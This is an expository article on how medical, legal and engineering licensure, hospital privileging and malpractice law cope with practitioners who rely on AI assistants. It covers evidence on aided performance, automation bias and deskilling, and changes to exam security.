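# Professional licensure and liability when competence depends on an AI assistant

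## How licences, credentials and negligence law work

Under professional licensure, a government permits named people to practise an occupation, such as medicine, law, engineering or flying, and bars everyone else from it. Professional liability law determines who compensates a patient or client after a practitioner's mistake. Lawmakers and judges designed both for human practitioners, whose skill examiners could test and courts could judge. Many practitioners now use an AI assistant, which is software that proposes a diagnosis, text, design or action for them to accept, change or reject. How well they do the job then depends partly on software that holds no licence and cannot be sued.

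In an invented case, a radiologist (a doctor who diagnoses from medical images) reads mammograms at a hospital that bought an AI assistant three years ago. She finds 85 of every 100 cancers in the scans when the assistant marks suspicious areas, and 75 without it. One morning a network failure takes the assistant offline. She reads the day's scans alone and reports one as clear although it shows a small tumour. Another doctor finds the cancer a year later, after it has spread.

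A radiologist's state medical board decides whether she may keep practising, and her hospital decides whether she may keep reading mammograms there. A court, or more often the insurers who settle before trial, decides who pays the patient. They work from different evidence and can reach different conclusions about the same morning's work.

### The licence

State medical boards, which license and discipline doctors in the United States, consider each applicant's medical school, supervised hospital training, national examination result, and mental, moral and physical fitness, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Licensure*. Doctors normally take the examination only at the start of their careers. Most states require them to renew their licences every year or two. To do so, they must show that they have not engaged in misconduct and, in nearly every state, that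 they have taken some continuing education. Renewal does not include a test of clinical skills such as reading scans. In Britain, the General Medical Council has a more demanding process called revalidation, in which yearly appraisals inform a decision every five years, but it does not require a new examination either.

The licence also has a broad scope of practice (the set of tasks the holder may legally perform), which includes nearly all of medicine. The radiologist's licence covers mammograms, and it would legally cover removing an appendix.

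Boards act on complaints and reports from patients, hospitals, other boards and government agencies. After an investigation and a hearing, they can order extra training, issue a reprimand or a fine, put the doctor on probation, restrict the licence (for example, by removing the right to prescribe), suspend it or revoke it. If a doctor poses an immediate danger to patients, a board can suspend the licence before investigating. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline* lists failure to meet the accepted standard of care as an example of unprofessional conduct. The missed tumour could therefore in principle come before the board, though a doctor would rarely lose the licence over one miss.

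Board discipline and lawsuits are separate processes. The Federation warns that malpractice payments are an unreliable measure of competence, because an insurer may settle without consulting the doctor and without anyone deciding who was at fault. Some boards still investigate a doctor after a set number of settlements.

### The hospital's permission

The hospital prevents a radiologist from removing an appendix. Credentialing is the hospital's check of a clinician's qualifications, and privileging is its permission to perform named procedures there. Hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, must follow federal rules on both. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *42 CFR 482.12* requires the hospital's governing body to select its medical staff on "individual character, competence, training, experience, and judgment", and 482.22 (2020)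 requires the existing medical staff to examine each candidate's credentials and appraise members periodically. According to NAMSS's *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical Staff* (2020), every patient's care must come from, or follow the orders of, a practitioner working within the privileges that the hospital granted.

Privileges are therefore narrower than a state licence, covering only specific kinds of work in one hospital. The hospital also has better information than the board, because it keeps the radiologist's past readings and can compare them with what was later found. It can withdraw her permission to read mammograms while still letting her read chest X-rays. But the federal criteria concern the individual and do not mention the equipment she uses.

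### Who pays

Malpractice is negligence by a professional, and the injured patient has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty is rarely disputed, since a doctor who reads a patient's scan owes that patient a duty of care. Breach means the doctor fell below the standard of care. Two lawyers, Olivia Osburn and Robert Botkin, describe that standard in *How artificial intelligence could redefine the responsible practice of medicine* (Physicians Practice, 2026) as the care, skill and judgment that a reasonably competent provider in the same or a similar specialty would exercise in similar circumstances. Other radiologists testify about what that standard is. A missed tumour does not prove breach, because competent radiologists miss some too. The patient's expert has to persuade the court that a competent radiologist would have caught this tumour on this scan.

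English courts defer somewhat more to doctors. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported what they did, even if other doctors disagree. Since the Bolitho decision of 1997, a judge can reject that opinion if it does not stand up to logic.

Causation is often the hardest element to prove in a claim over a missed cancer. The patient must show that an earlier diagnosis would probably have changed the outcome, and some tumours are already incurable by the time anyone could see them. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay had cut an English patient's chance of surviving ten years free of disease from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords refused compensation because, even with a 42% chance, the patient probably would not have recovered. In *Herskovits v Group Health* (1983), the supreme court of Washington State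 let a family sue over a fall in the patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. Many American states now allow some claim for a lost chance.

Damage is the injury, such as harsher treatment, lost earnings, pain or death. If, the following week, a colleague had caught the tumour the radiologist missed and the delay had done no harm, the patient would have no claim, although the medical board could still act.

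Product liability law holds the maker of a product responsible for harm caused by its defects. American courts recognise defects of manufacture, where one unit was made incorrectly, defects of design, where every unit is unreasonably dangerous, and inadequate instructions or warnings. Copies of a program are identical, so a claim over an AI assistant would mostly concern its design (for example, training images that included too few women with dense breasts) or its warnings. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a medical product meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, which tends to shift the claim back towards the radiologist. In the invented case the assistant was not running, so the patient would have to argue that the outage itself was the defect.

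An employer is liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability or, in America, *respondeat superior*. Hospital doctors in Britain's National Health Service are mostly employees, so the NHS body that employs them is liable. Many American radiologists belong to independent groups that contract with the hospital, which can then often avoid vicarious liability, unless the patient reasonably believed the doctor worked for the hospital. A hospital can also be negligent in its own right. In *Darling v Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965) the Illinois supreme court upheld a verdict against a hospital whose staff had failed to monitor the treatment of a young man's broken leg, which he lost. Later courts extended this liability to hospitals that carelessly grant doctors privileges to practise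 there.

### Why an assistant strains these rules

All of this assumes that practitioners carry their competence with them, but the hypothetical radiologist's competence depends partly on her software. She finds 85 cancers in 100 with it and 75 without it. Suppose that a typical colleague who has never used an assistant finds 80. She holds the same licence whether or not the software is working. The hospital's appraisal probably shows a figure close to 85, because she nearly always reads with the assistant on, and her unassisted rate goes unrecorded until the network fails.

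Negligence law takes account of circumstances, but it is unclear which ones count. If the court compares the radiologist with others reading without the software, her weak average is only background, and the dispute is still about how she read this one scan. The patient's lawyers might do better to argue that a careful radiologist who knew how much she relied on the software would have postponed the day's list. The breach would then be the decision to go ahead with the list, which the hospital may have made.

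Osburn and Botkin write that care that was acceptable without AI five years ago may not satisfy a jury or a medical board today, so a doctor could be at fault for not using the tool. They also doubt that an "AI told me so" defence will work for a doctor who exercised no independent judgment, and they worry that radiologists who see only images the software has already marked will lose the ability to read images without it. Physicians Practice published these points as commentary, based on argument rather than decided cases.

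A vendor may update the software several times between licence renewals, or the hospital may switch vendors. Afterwards the radiologist and the software together might find 88 cancers in 100, or 82, and no licensing board would know. Updates also complicate proof of negligence. After a missed cancer, lawyers can run the old scan through the assistant to see whether it would have marked the tumour. This evidence is less prone to hindsight bias than the opinion of a human expert who already knows the answer. But if the vendor has since replaced the version the radiologist used and nobody kept a copy, the rerun tests different software.

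### Assistants and autonomous AI

Autonomous AI performs a professional task without a licensed person reviewing each case. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist interpreting the image. When a professional uses an AI assistant, that person's licence is always at stake, but an autonomous system may involve only a maker and a clinic.

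Whether software is an assistant or autonomous depends on how people use it, not on how capable it is. The same mammography program is an assistant if a radiologist reads every scan and autonomous if the hospital files its "clear" results without anyone reading them. In between are cases where a doctor reviews the results only nominally. A doctor who approves a hundred results an hour will probably be blamed for mistakes as though the review were real.

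According to JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 policies of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, call for physician oversight of AI in patient care. The policies also oppose using autonomous systems in place of physician review in insurance coverage decisions.

### How many practitioners use AI

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of the 1,342 physicians who answered its question on AI use had built at least one of 17 listed uses into their practice. The survey was conducted in January and February and had 1,692 respondents. The 72% is a better measure of use than the usual figure of 81%, which also includes the 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered. The association's press release described the 81% as physicians who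 use AI in their practices, but the report labels it "any awareness or use".

Much of that use is reading and paperwork. Some 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 30% used it to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. About one in six doctors are therefore in something like the invented radiologist's position, though the share among radiologists may well be higher. When physicians ranked seven regulatory actions that would make them trust and adopt AI, 31% put clear liability rules first.

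Estimates of generative AI use at work in law range from 53% to 83%, and pollsters counted different things. The plainest question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. Any use counts, however rare. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the share in legal occupations, which include paralegals, at 65% in the first quarter of 2026 and 53% in the second. The drop is more likely noise than a real decline, since each wave reaches about 5,000 people and probably only a few dozen of them work in law.

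Surveys from within the profession generally report higher use. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reported that use among Texas attorneys rose from 30% in 2024 to 62%. LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) covered a survey by the legal software company 8am, which found 69% of respondents using general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for work and 42% using tools built for lawyers, but more than a third of the respondents were paralegals or administrative staff. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) put use at 70% of law-firm attorneys, counting only those who use AI at least once a week. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) based its figure on more than 700 lawyers. People who answer such surveys may use AI more than those who don't.

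The evidence on engineering is less clear. Bick and colleagues found that 63% of workers in architecture and engineering occupations used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 48% a quarter earlier. The Engineering Management Institute's *The Present & Future of Work in Engineering & Architecture* (2026) reports that 88% of some 300 professionals use AI tools at work, but only 21% use them daily. In a survey by the software company Bluebeam, reported by the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025), only 27% of 1,000 architecture, engineering and construction professionals worldwide said they use AI "in their operations". Respondents probably took that question to be about their firm rather than their own work. None of these figures is for licensed engineers alone.

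Estimates of AI use across the whole economy also vary. Federal Reserve staff, as summarised by TechInformed, reported that about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. They attributed the differences to who answers, how the question is worded and how much use counts.

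Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, treat their figures as a lower bound, because people may not notice AI that sits inside other software. Their definition also covers only programs that create text, images, audio or video, so a tool that just marks suspicious areas on a mammogram would fall outside it. They found that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI. A profession that splits near the middle gives a court little guidance on what a reasonably competent practitioner does. Bick and colleagues suggest that fear of liability may be holding down use in work that involves care or safety. In their summary for Equitable Growth (2026), they name prescribing as a task where use falls well short of what researchers had predicted, and point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors.

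## What an AI assistant does to a practitioner's performance and skill

The hypothetical radiologist found more cancers with her assistant than without it. Researchers have measured real practitioners' aided performance, which is how well they do with an assistant, and their unaided skill, which is how well they do without one. They have also measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. A single doctor can do better on average with the assistant, do worse on the cases where it errs, and score lower than she used to when it is unavailable.

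### Aided performance

The best evidence of a gain comes from mammography. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual reading, and that their reading workload fell by 44%. Missed tumours tend to surface between screening rounds, and cancers found in that period were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). But the trial compared two radiologists with a combination of software and, for most scans, one radiologist, so it does not show what a radiologist used to the software would find without it.

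In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and software can mark possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which the software raised that rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058. But Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a pooled analysis that found no benefit among experienced doctors in everyday practice.

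Diagnosis from a patient's full history is harder for an AI assistant to improve. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors wrote their own questions to the model, so they may not have seen the answers that scored 92%.

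Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring to test whether a better design would close the gap. They gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the doctor's, list where the two disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and doctors who answered first and then revised with its help scored 82%. The score without AI was 75%, but it came from the first answers of the doctors who later revised, so some of their seven-point gain may come from taking a second look. Design clearly mattered, but neither group's score differed significantly from that of the AI alone, which averaged 87%.

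In the same trial, the doctors' answers apparently influenced the AI's, which makes the AI a weaker check on the doctors. When the doctors answered first, all three of their diagnoses reappeared in the AI's own list in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

AI assistance also improves performance on written cases more easily than it improves patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with a language model inside the medical record and 51 to work without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers found no sign of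 harm and concluded that any benefit is probably modest.

Trials of AI in legal work have mostly used students. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had upper-level law students complete six legal tasks with no AI, with a reasoning model (OpenAI's o1-preview), or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources and bases its answers on them. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI and lawyer productivity* (2025). AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that productivity rose by 38% to 140% on five of the tasks. Students with Vincent AI submitted invented material about as often as students with no AI, while the reasoning model deepened the analysis but also introduced invented material. An AI assistant can therefore improve the average quality of a lawyer's work while raising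 the risk of the kind of error that gets lawyers into trouble.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with smaller gains. In one, 59 students saved a lot of time with GPT-4, but the quality of their work barely changed. In another, with 206 students, highlighting the key passages of a complaint cut the time by 30%, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. The paper's own trial tested an assistant for checking debt cases in which the defendant never responded. People using it were faster and more accurate, perhaps because it cited and highlighted the passages behind its output so people could check them.

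### When a human check helps

Simple arithmetic explains how a competent person can fail to improve on a machine. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases. The human reviewing its output catches a share d of its errors, and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct outputs. (An override is a decision to reject the assistant's output.) Two kinds of error survive the review: AI errors that the human missed, and correct outputs that the human spoiled. The pair's error rate is therefore

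e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The AI alone errs at rate e. Subtracting one from the other shows that the check reduces errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI errs in 5% of cases (e), the reviewer catches 40% of those errors (d), and the reviewer spoils 2% of correct outputs (f). In 1,000 cases the AI makes 50 errors, of which the reviewer catches 20 and misses 30. The reviewer also spoils 19 of the 950 correct outputs. The total is 49 errors, or 4.9%, so reviewing 1,000 cases removes a net one error. If d falls to 10%, the reviewer misses 45 errors and still spoils 19 outputs, which gives an error rate of 6.4%, worse than the AI alone.

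The better the AI, the harder it is for the reviewer to help, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. With f held at 2%:

| AI errors per 1,000 cases | Correct outputs the human spoils | Share of AI errors the human must catch to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 50 | 19 | 38% |
| 25 | 19.5 | 78% |
| 10 | 19.8 | Impossible |

As the model's error rate approaches zero, the pair's error rate approaches the rate at which the human changes correct answers to wrong ones. A better model therefore improves the pair only until those mistaken changes dominate. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports a pattern that would fit this. On consulting and data-analysis tasks, the quality of the AI's output rose steadily with the computing power behind the model, but the quality of work by people using those models did not rise.

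The model counts all errors as equally bad. In the 6.4% example the human catches 5 errors and creates 19, which still does more good than harm if each caught error is a missed cancer, each new one only sends a healthy woman for another scan, and a missed cancer is more than about four times as bad as a needless scan. Most people would put the ratio far higher. The model also compares the pair only with the AI alone. If the human working alone would err 10% of the time, a pair that errs 6.4% of the time is still better for the patient. Finally, a person's d and f vary with the task, the display and how much the reviewer trusts the software.

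### Automation bias

In the model, automation bias means a low d. The most direct way to measure it is to plant errors in the advice and see who follows them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Researchers gave 44 doctors six written cases with diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which the doctors were free to ignore. Every doctor had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

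Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9%, while those offered flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the gap on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. The group offered flawed advice also named the correct leading diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

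The course may have helped somewhat, though it did not make the doctors immune to flawed advice. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained doctors to compare with, so it cannot show whether training works. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice left the doctors worse off than no advice.

Warnings on individual cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three cases out of six. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the average judgment of three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The method works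 only when the other models detect the error. They may detect planted errors more easily than errors a language model makes by itself, since models can miss the same things.

Experience protects people somewhat more. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly was:

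| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the formula, the right-hand column is d, the middle column is 1 − f, and e is 12 in 40, or 30%. The inexperienced radiologists and the "AI" together would err about 38% of the time, the middle group about 36% and the very experienced about 29%. Only the last group would do better than the suggestions alone, by one percentage point. These rates do not transfer to a clinic, where software errs far less than 30% of the time and radiologists know that a patient is waiting for the result. Radiologists also disagree with one another about these ratings, which inflates f. But the experiment does suggest that a hospital should not expect equal protection from every licensed person who reviews the software's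 suggestions.

An assistant can mislead a practitioner by marking nothing as well as by giving wrong advice. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many software errors. The result still matters for lawsuits over missed cancers, because the absence of a mark may have reassured a radiologist who read the scan as clear.

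*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice raised the probability of a right decision about tenfold, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review adds that trainees and non-specialists accept wrong output more often, and that people defer more when output is hard to verify. Explanations from the software do not reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. People also defer to human experts. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same bad advice did similar damage whether doctors thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

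Real AI advice is right more often than not, and its net effect can still be good. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who revised their answers after seeing the AI's analysis improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. Eleven of the 12 worse answers lost only one point. A patient in one of those 12 cases would still have a grievance, and the 52 improvements would be a weak defence in court.

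### Loss of unaided skill

Deskilling is the loss of unaided skill through reliance on a machine. The evidence for it in medicine comes mainly from one study of colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of four Polish centres that introduced polyp-marking software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was used, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

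In the three months before the software arrived, these doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done on days without the software. The drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to prompts become less motivated and less focused without them.

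The study compares two periods without a control group of centres that never installed the software, so other changes that winter could be responsible for the difference. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the vacant appointments from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for what they knew about the patients, but the records of 37% of them lacked a reason for the examination. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.

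Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software switched on, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before anyone had the software. If using the software made doctors less skilled, switching it on made up for only about half of the drop in detection. If the patients changed, both later figures would be low for that reason, and the doctors may not have lost any skill. Comparing examinations with and without the software cannot show which explanation is right.

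Some details also point to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to fall back toward the average. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates fell the most, by 8.4 and 12.1 points. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a smaller drop that chance could explain. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so any loss of skill seems to have affected the detection of less dangerous growths.

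Budzyń and colleagues also infer that randomised trials of the software exaggerate its benefit if regular use makes doctors worse at working without it. The trials compare the software with colonoscopies that the same doctors do unaided, so the comparison group would be below their old standard.

Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, ran a prospective trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which needs no laboratory confirmation. The rates for the six experienced doctors were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% across the phases. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and fell to 36.3% without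 it, and after adjustment the last figure was no different from the first. Neither group showed a lasting loss or gain in skill.

The Norwegian result does not clearly contradict the Polish one. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so the intervals overlap a little. More importantly, the Polish doctors worked without the software on alternate days during the period when they were using it, whereas the Norwegians were studied after it had been removed for good. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once the tool is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians, who gained nothing from the software while they had it, may never have relied on it much.

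For the invented radiologist, whose assistant failed in the middle of routine use, the Polish conditions are the closer match.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues (2026), found that detection without AI held steady over three years of using it. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve on their own over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill is therefore weak so far, but the worry is plausible because researchers have found that heavy use of automation erodes pilots' manual flying. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to letters about their paper, say the study was meant to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

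In one of those letters, published in the same journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) dispute the word "deskilling" and prefer "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this is harmless as long as the institution preserves the abilities it needs when the software is unavailable or misleading. They recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular work with the software off.

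A reviewer catches the software's errors with the same skill she would use to work without it. If that skill declines, she catches fewer of the errors, and she and the software together perform worse even when the software is working normally.

### Trainees who never acquire the skill

Never-skilling happens when trainees fail to acquire a skill, rather than lose one, because a machine did the task while they were learning. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists in Israel, raised this concern in another letter about the Polish study. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was marking polyps. They take this to mean that doctors stop searching and wait for a mark. A trainee who learns that way might never develop the systematic search of a good endoscopist. Levartovsky and Kopylov want training programmes to hold regular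 sessions with the AI off.

The concern that AI assistance impedes trainees' learning is plausible, but hardly anyone has tested it directly. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review, warns that trainees may rely on a language model for answers and stop generating their own list of possible diagnoses, but it bases this warning largely on opinion pieces and surveys. The less experienced doctors in Norway performed no worse without the software after using it, which is somewhat reassuring. However, they had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase and still showed no adjusted improvement. The software may have held back their learning, or doctors may simply reach their plateau early. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies.

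Four University of Minnesota professors ran a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. They tested whether students who rely on AI early in a project understand the material less well and reason worse later, without it. Centennial Man's *To AI or not to AI…* (2026) reproduces the abstract, which describes the trial as the first empirical test of this concern. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) concludes from the trial that AI helps with specific, well-defined tasks when lawyers can assess its output themselves, but may be counterproductive when it replaces careful reasoning. It leaves open how years of sustained reliance affect learning.

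A direct test of never-skilling would compare the unaided work of trainees who had used the assistant since their first case with that of trainees who learned without it. The Norwegian doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before they first used the software, and the Minnesota students were already well into law school.

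## Whether exams and renewals should test people with or without the assistant

For many practitioners, a licensing exam is the last time anyone checks their unaided skill. Examiners in medicine, law, accountancy and engineering all keep AI assistants out, mainly by controlling the room and the computer, because they cannot reliably recognise an AI-written answer afterwards.

### What candidates may use

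American doctors take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) at test centres. USMLE's *Examination Day & Testing* requires candidates to leave phones, watches, notes and formulas in a locker. Staff scan candidates for hidden devices, ask them to turn out their pockets, inspect their glasses, and check them again after breaks. A candidate who breaks the rules can lose their score, be banned, and get a permanent note on their transcript.

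Law candidates get more help. Some American states and territories introduced the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination in July 2026. According to NCBE's *Official Examinees' Guide to the NextGen UBE* (2025), candidates work on their own laptops in a supervised room, using a secure browser with a spell checker. For some questions, the browser also displays statutes, court opinions and case documents. Candidates must know the topics starred in the exam outline from memory. Standalone multiple-choice questions carry 49% of the marks, and tasks that can come with documents carry the other 51%.

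Accountancy and engineering candidates may use calculating tools in their licensing exams. The American accountancy exam includes a spreadsheet, according to AICPA & CIMA's *CPA Exam Spreadsheet FAQ* (2023). *What to Bring to the CPA Exam*, by the exam-preparation company UWorld, adds that candidates must use the built-in calculator, not their own. Engineering candidates may bring a calculator if it is on the permitted list. The 2026 list in NCEES's *Fall 2026 Exam Changes Member Board Memo* is unchanged from the year before and includes only a few scientific models from Hewlett-Packard, Casio and Texas Instruments.

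### The return to test centres

Supervising a candidate at home is much harder, and several bodies stopped doing it in 2025 and 2026. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a British body with students worldwide, stopped selling remote sittings of its on-demand exams in November 2025 and moved its scheduled exams into test centres from March 2026. Countries without a centre are exempt. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* cites only security "as technology evolves". *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, reports that AI tools had brought cheating to a "tipping point" and cites the explanation of ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, that it had outpaced the safeguards. The change affected a minority of ACCA students, because most already chose a centre.

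LSAC, which runs the American law school admission test, made a similar move in August 2026, with exceptions for some medical needs and extreme hardship. The test is for entry to law school rather than the profession, but it has the same security problem.

Daily Journal's *After last year's bar exam disaster, state must adopt NextGen* recounts California's February 2025 bar exam, which a contractor ran remotely. Many candidates could not reach the platform or suffered crashes. The State Bar later admitted that a test-design specialist had used AI to draft 23 of the questions. State Bar of California's *Board Recommends NextGen Uniform Bar Exam* records the board's choice of NextGen as the replacement for 2028, and NCBE now lists California among the states that have adopted it.

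Nursing boards, by contrast, are slowly moving towards remote exams. During the pandemic the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) spent three months getting test centres reopened, and it does not want to depend on them again. NCSBN's *The Necessity of Innovation* (2025) describes work on an online version of the nursing licence exam, with no launch date. The council's chief executive, Phil Dickison, thinks today's remote exams are not secure enough and that the council has to build something new.

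### Calculators and open books

Boards have already accepted calculators in engineering exams, because those exams were never meant to measure arithmetic. A candidate still has to choose the right equation and enter the right numbers, and any two approved calculators then give the same answer. But since April 2004 the engineering examiners have enforced a ban on graphing calculators, many of which can store text and programs. Texas Instruments, which makes several of the banned models, says the reason is test security, not product quality.

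Open-book exams rest on a different argument, that practitioners do look things up and should. *Next Generation Bar Exam Still Sucks* (2023), an opinion piece on the legal news site Above the Law, argues that "the practice of law is open-book" and that a lawyer who advised a client from memory, without research and against the clock, would risk sanctions. Engineers used to carry their own reference books into the professional exam. They now search an on-screen handbook whose contents the examiners choose.

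A book can give a candidate the rule, but the candidate must still apply it to the facts. The bar examiners also allow about an hour for a long writing task, which is too little time for someone who has never studied the subject to learn it from the case file.

An AI assistant can choose the equation, apply the rule and write the answer, which is the work examiners are trying to measure. Calculators took over arithmetic that examiners were not trying to test. In 2023 GPT-4 scored above the pass mark on the bar exam and on practice questions for the medical licensing exam, and current models are far stronger. A time limit would not stop candidates from relying on the assistant, because it can read the exam materials in seconds.

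The comparison with calculators also fails for practical reasons. An approved calculator works the same way every year, but a vendor can change an AI assistant between two sittings. Two candidates who word the same problem differently may get different answers, and some of those answers will be wrong. Most of the strongest assistants also need an internet connection, through which a candidate could reach another person. Examiners could supply one frozen version on a closed network, as they do with the spreadsheet, but it would soon be out of date and few candidates would use it at work.

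### What renewal checks

Entry exams cannot detect deskilling, because it happens afterwards. Renewal could, but most licences are renewed without a test. From 2027, doctors renewing a Colorado licence will need to have completed 30 hours of accredited education in the preceding two years. CU Anschutz's *Colorado physicians take note! Big changes are coming to CME requirements* (2025) explains that doctors will attest to their own hours and that the state will audit up to 5% of renewals a year.

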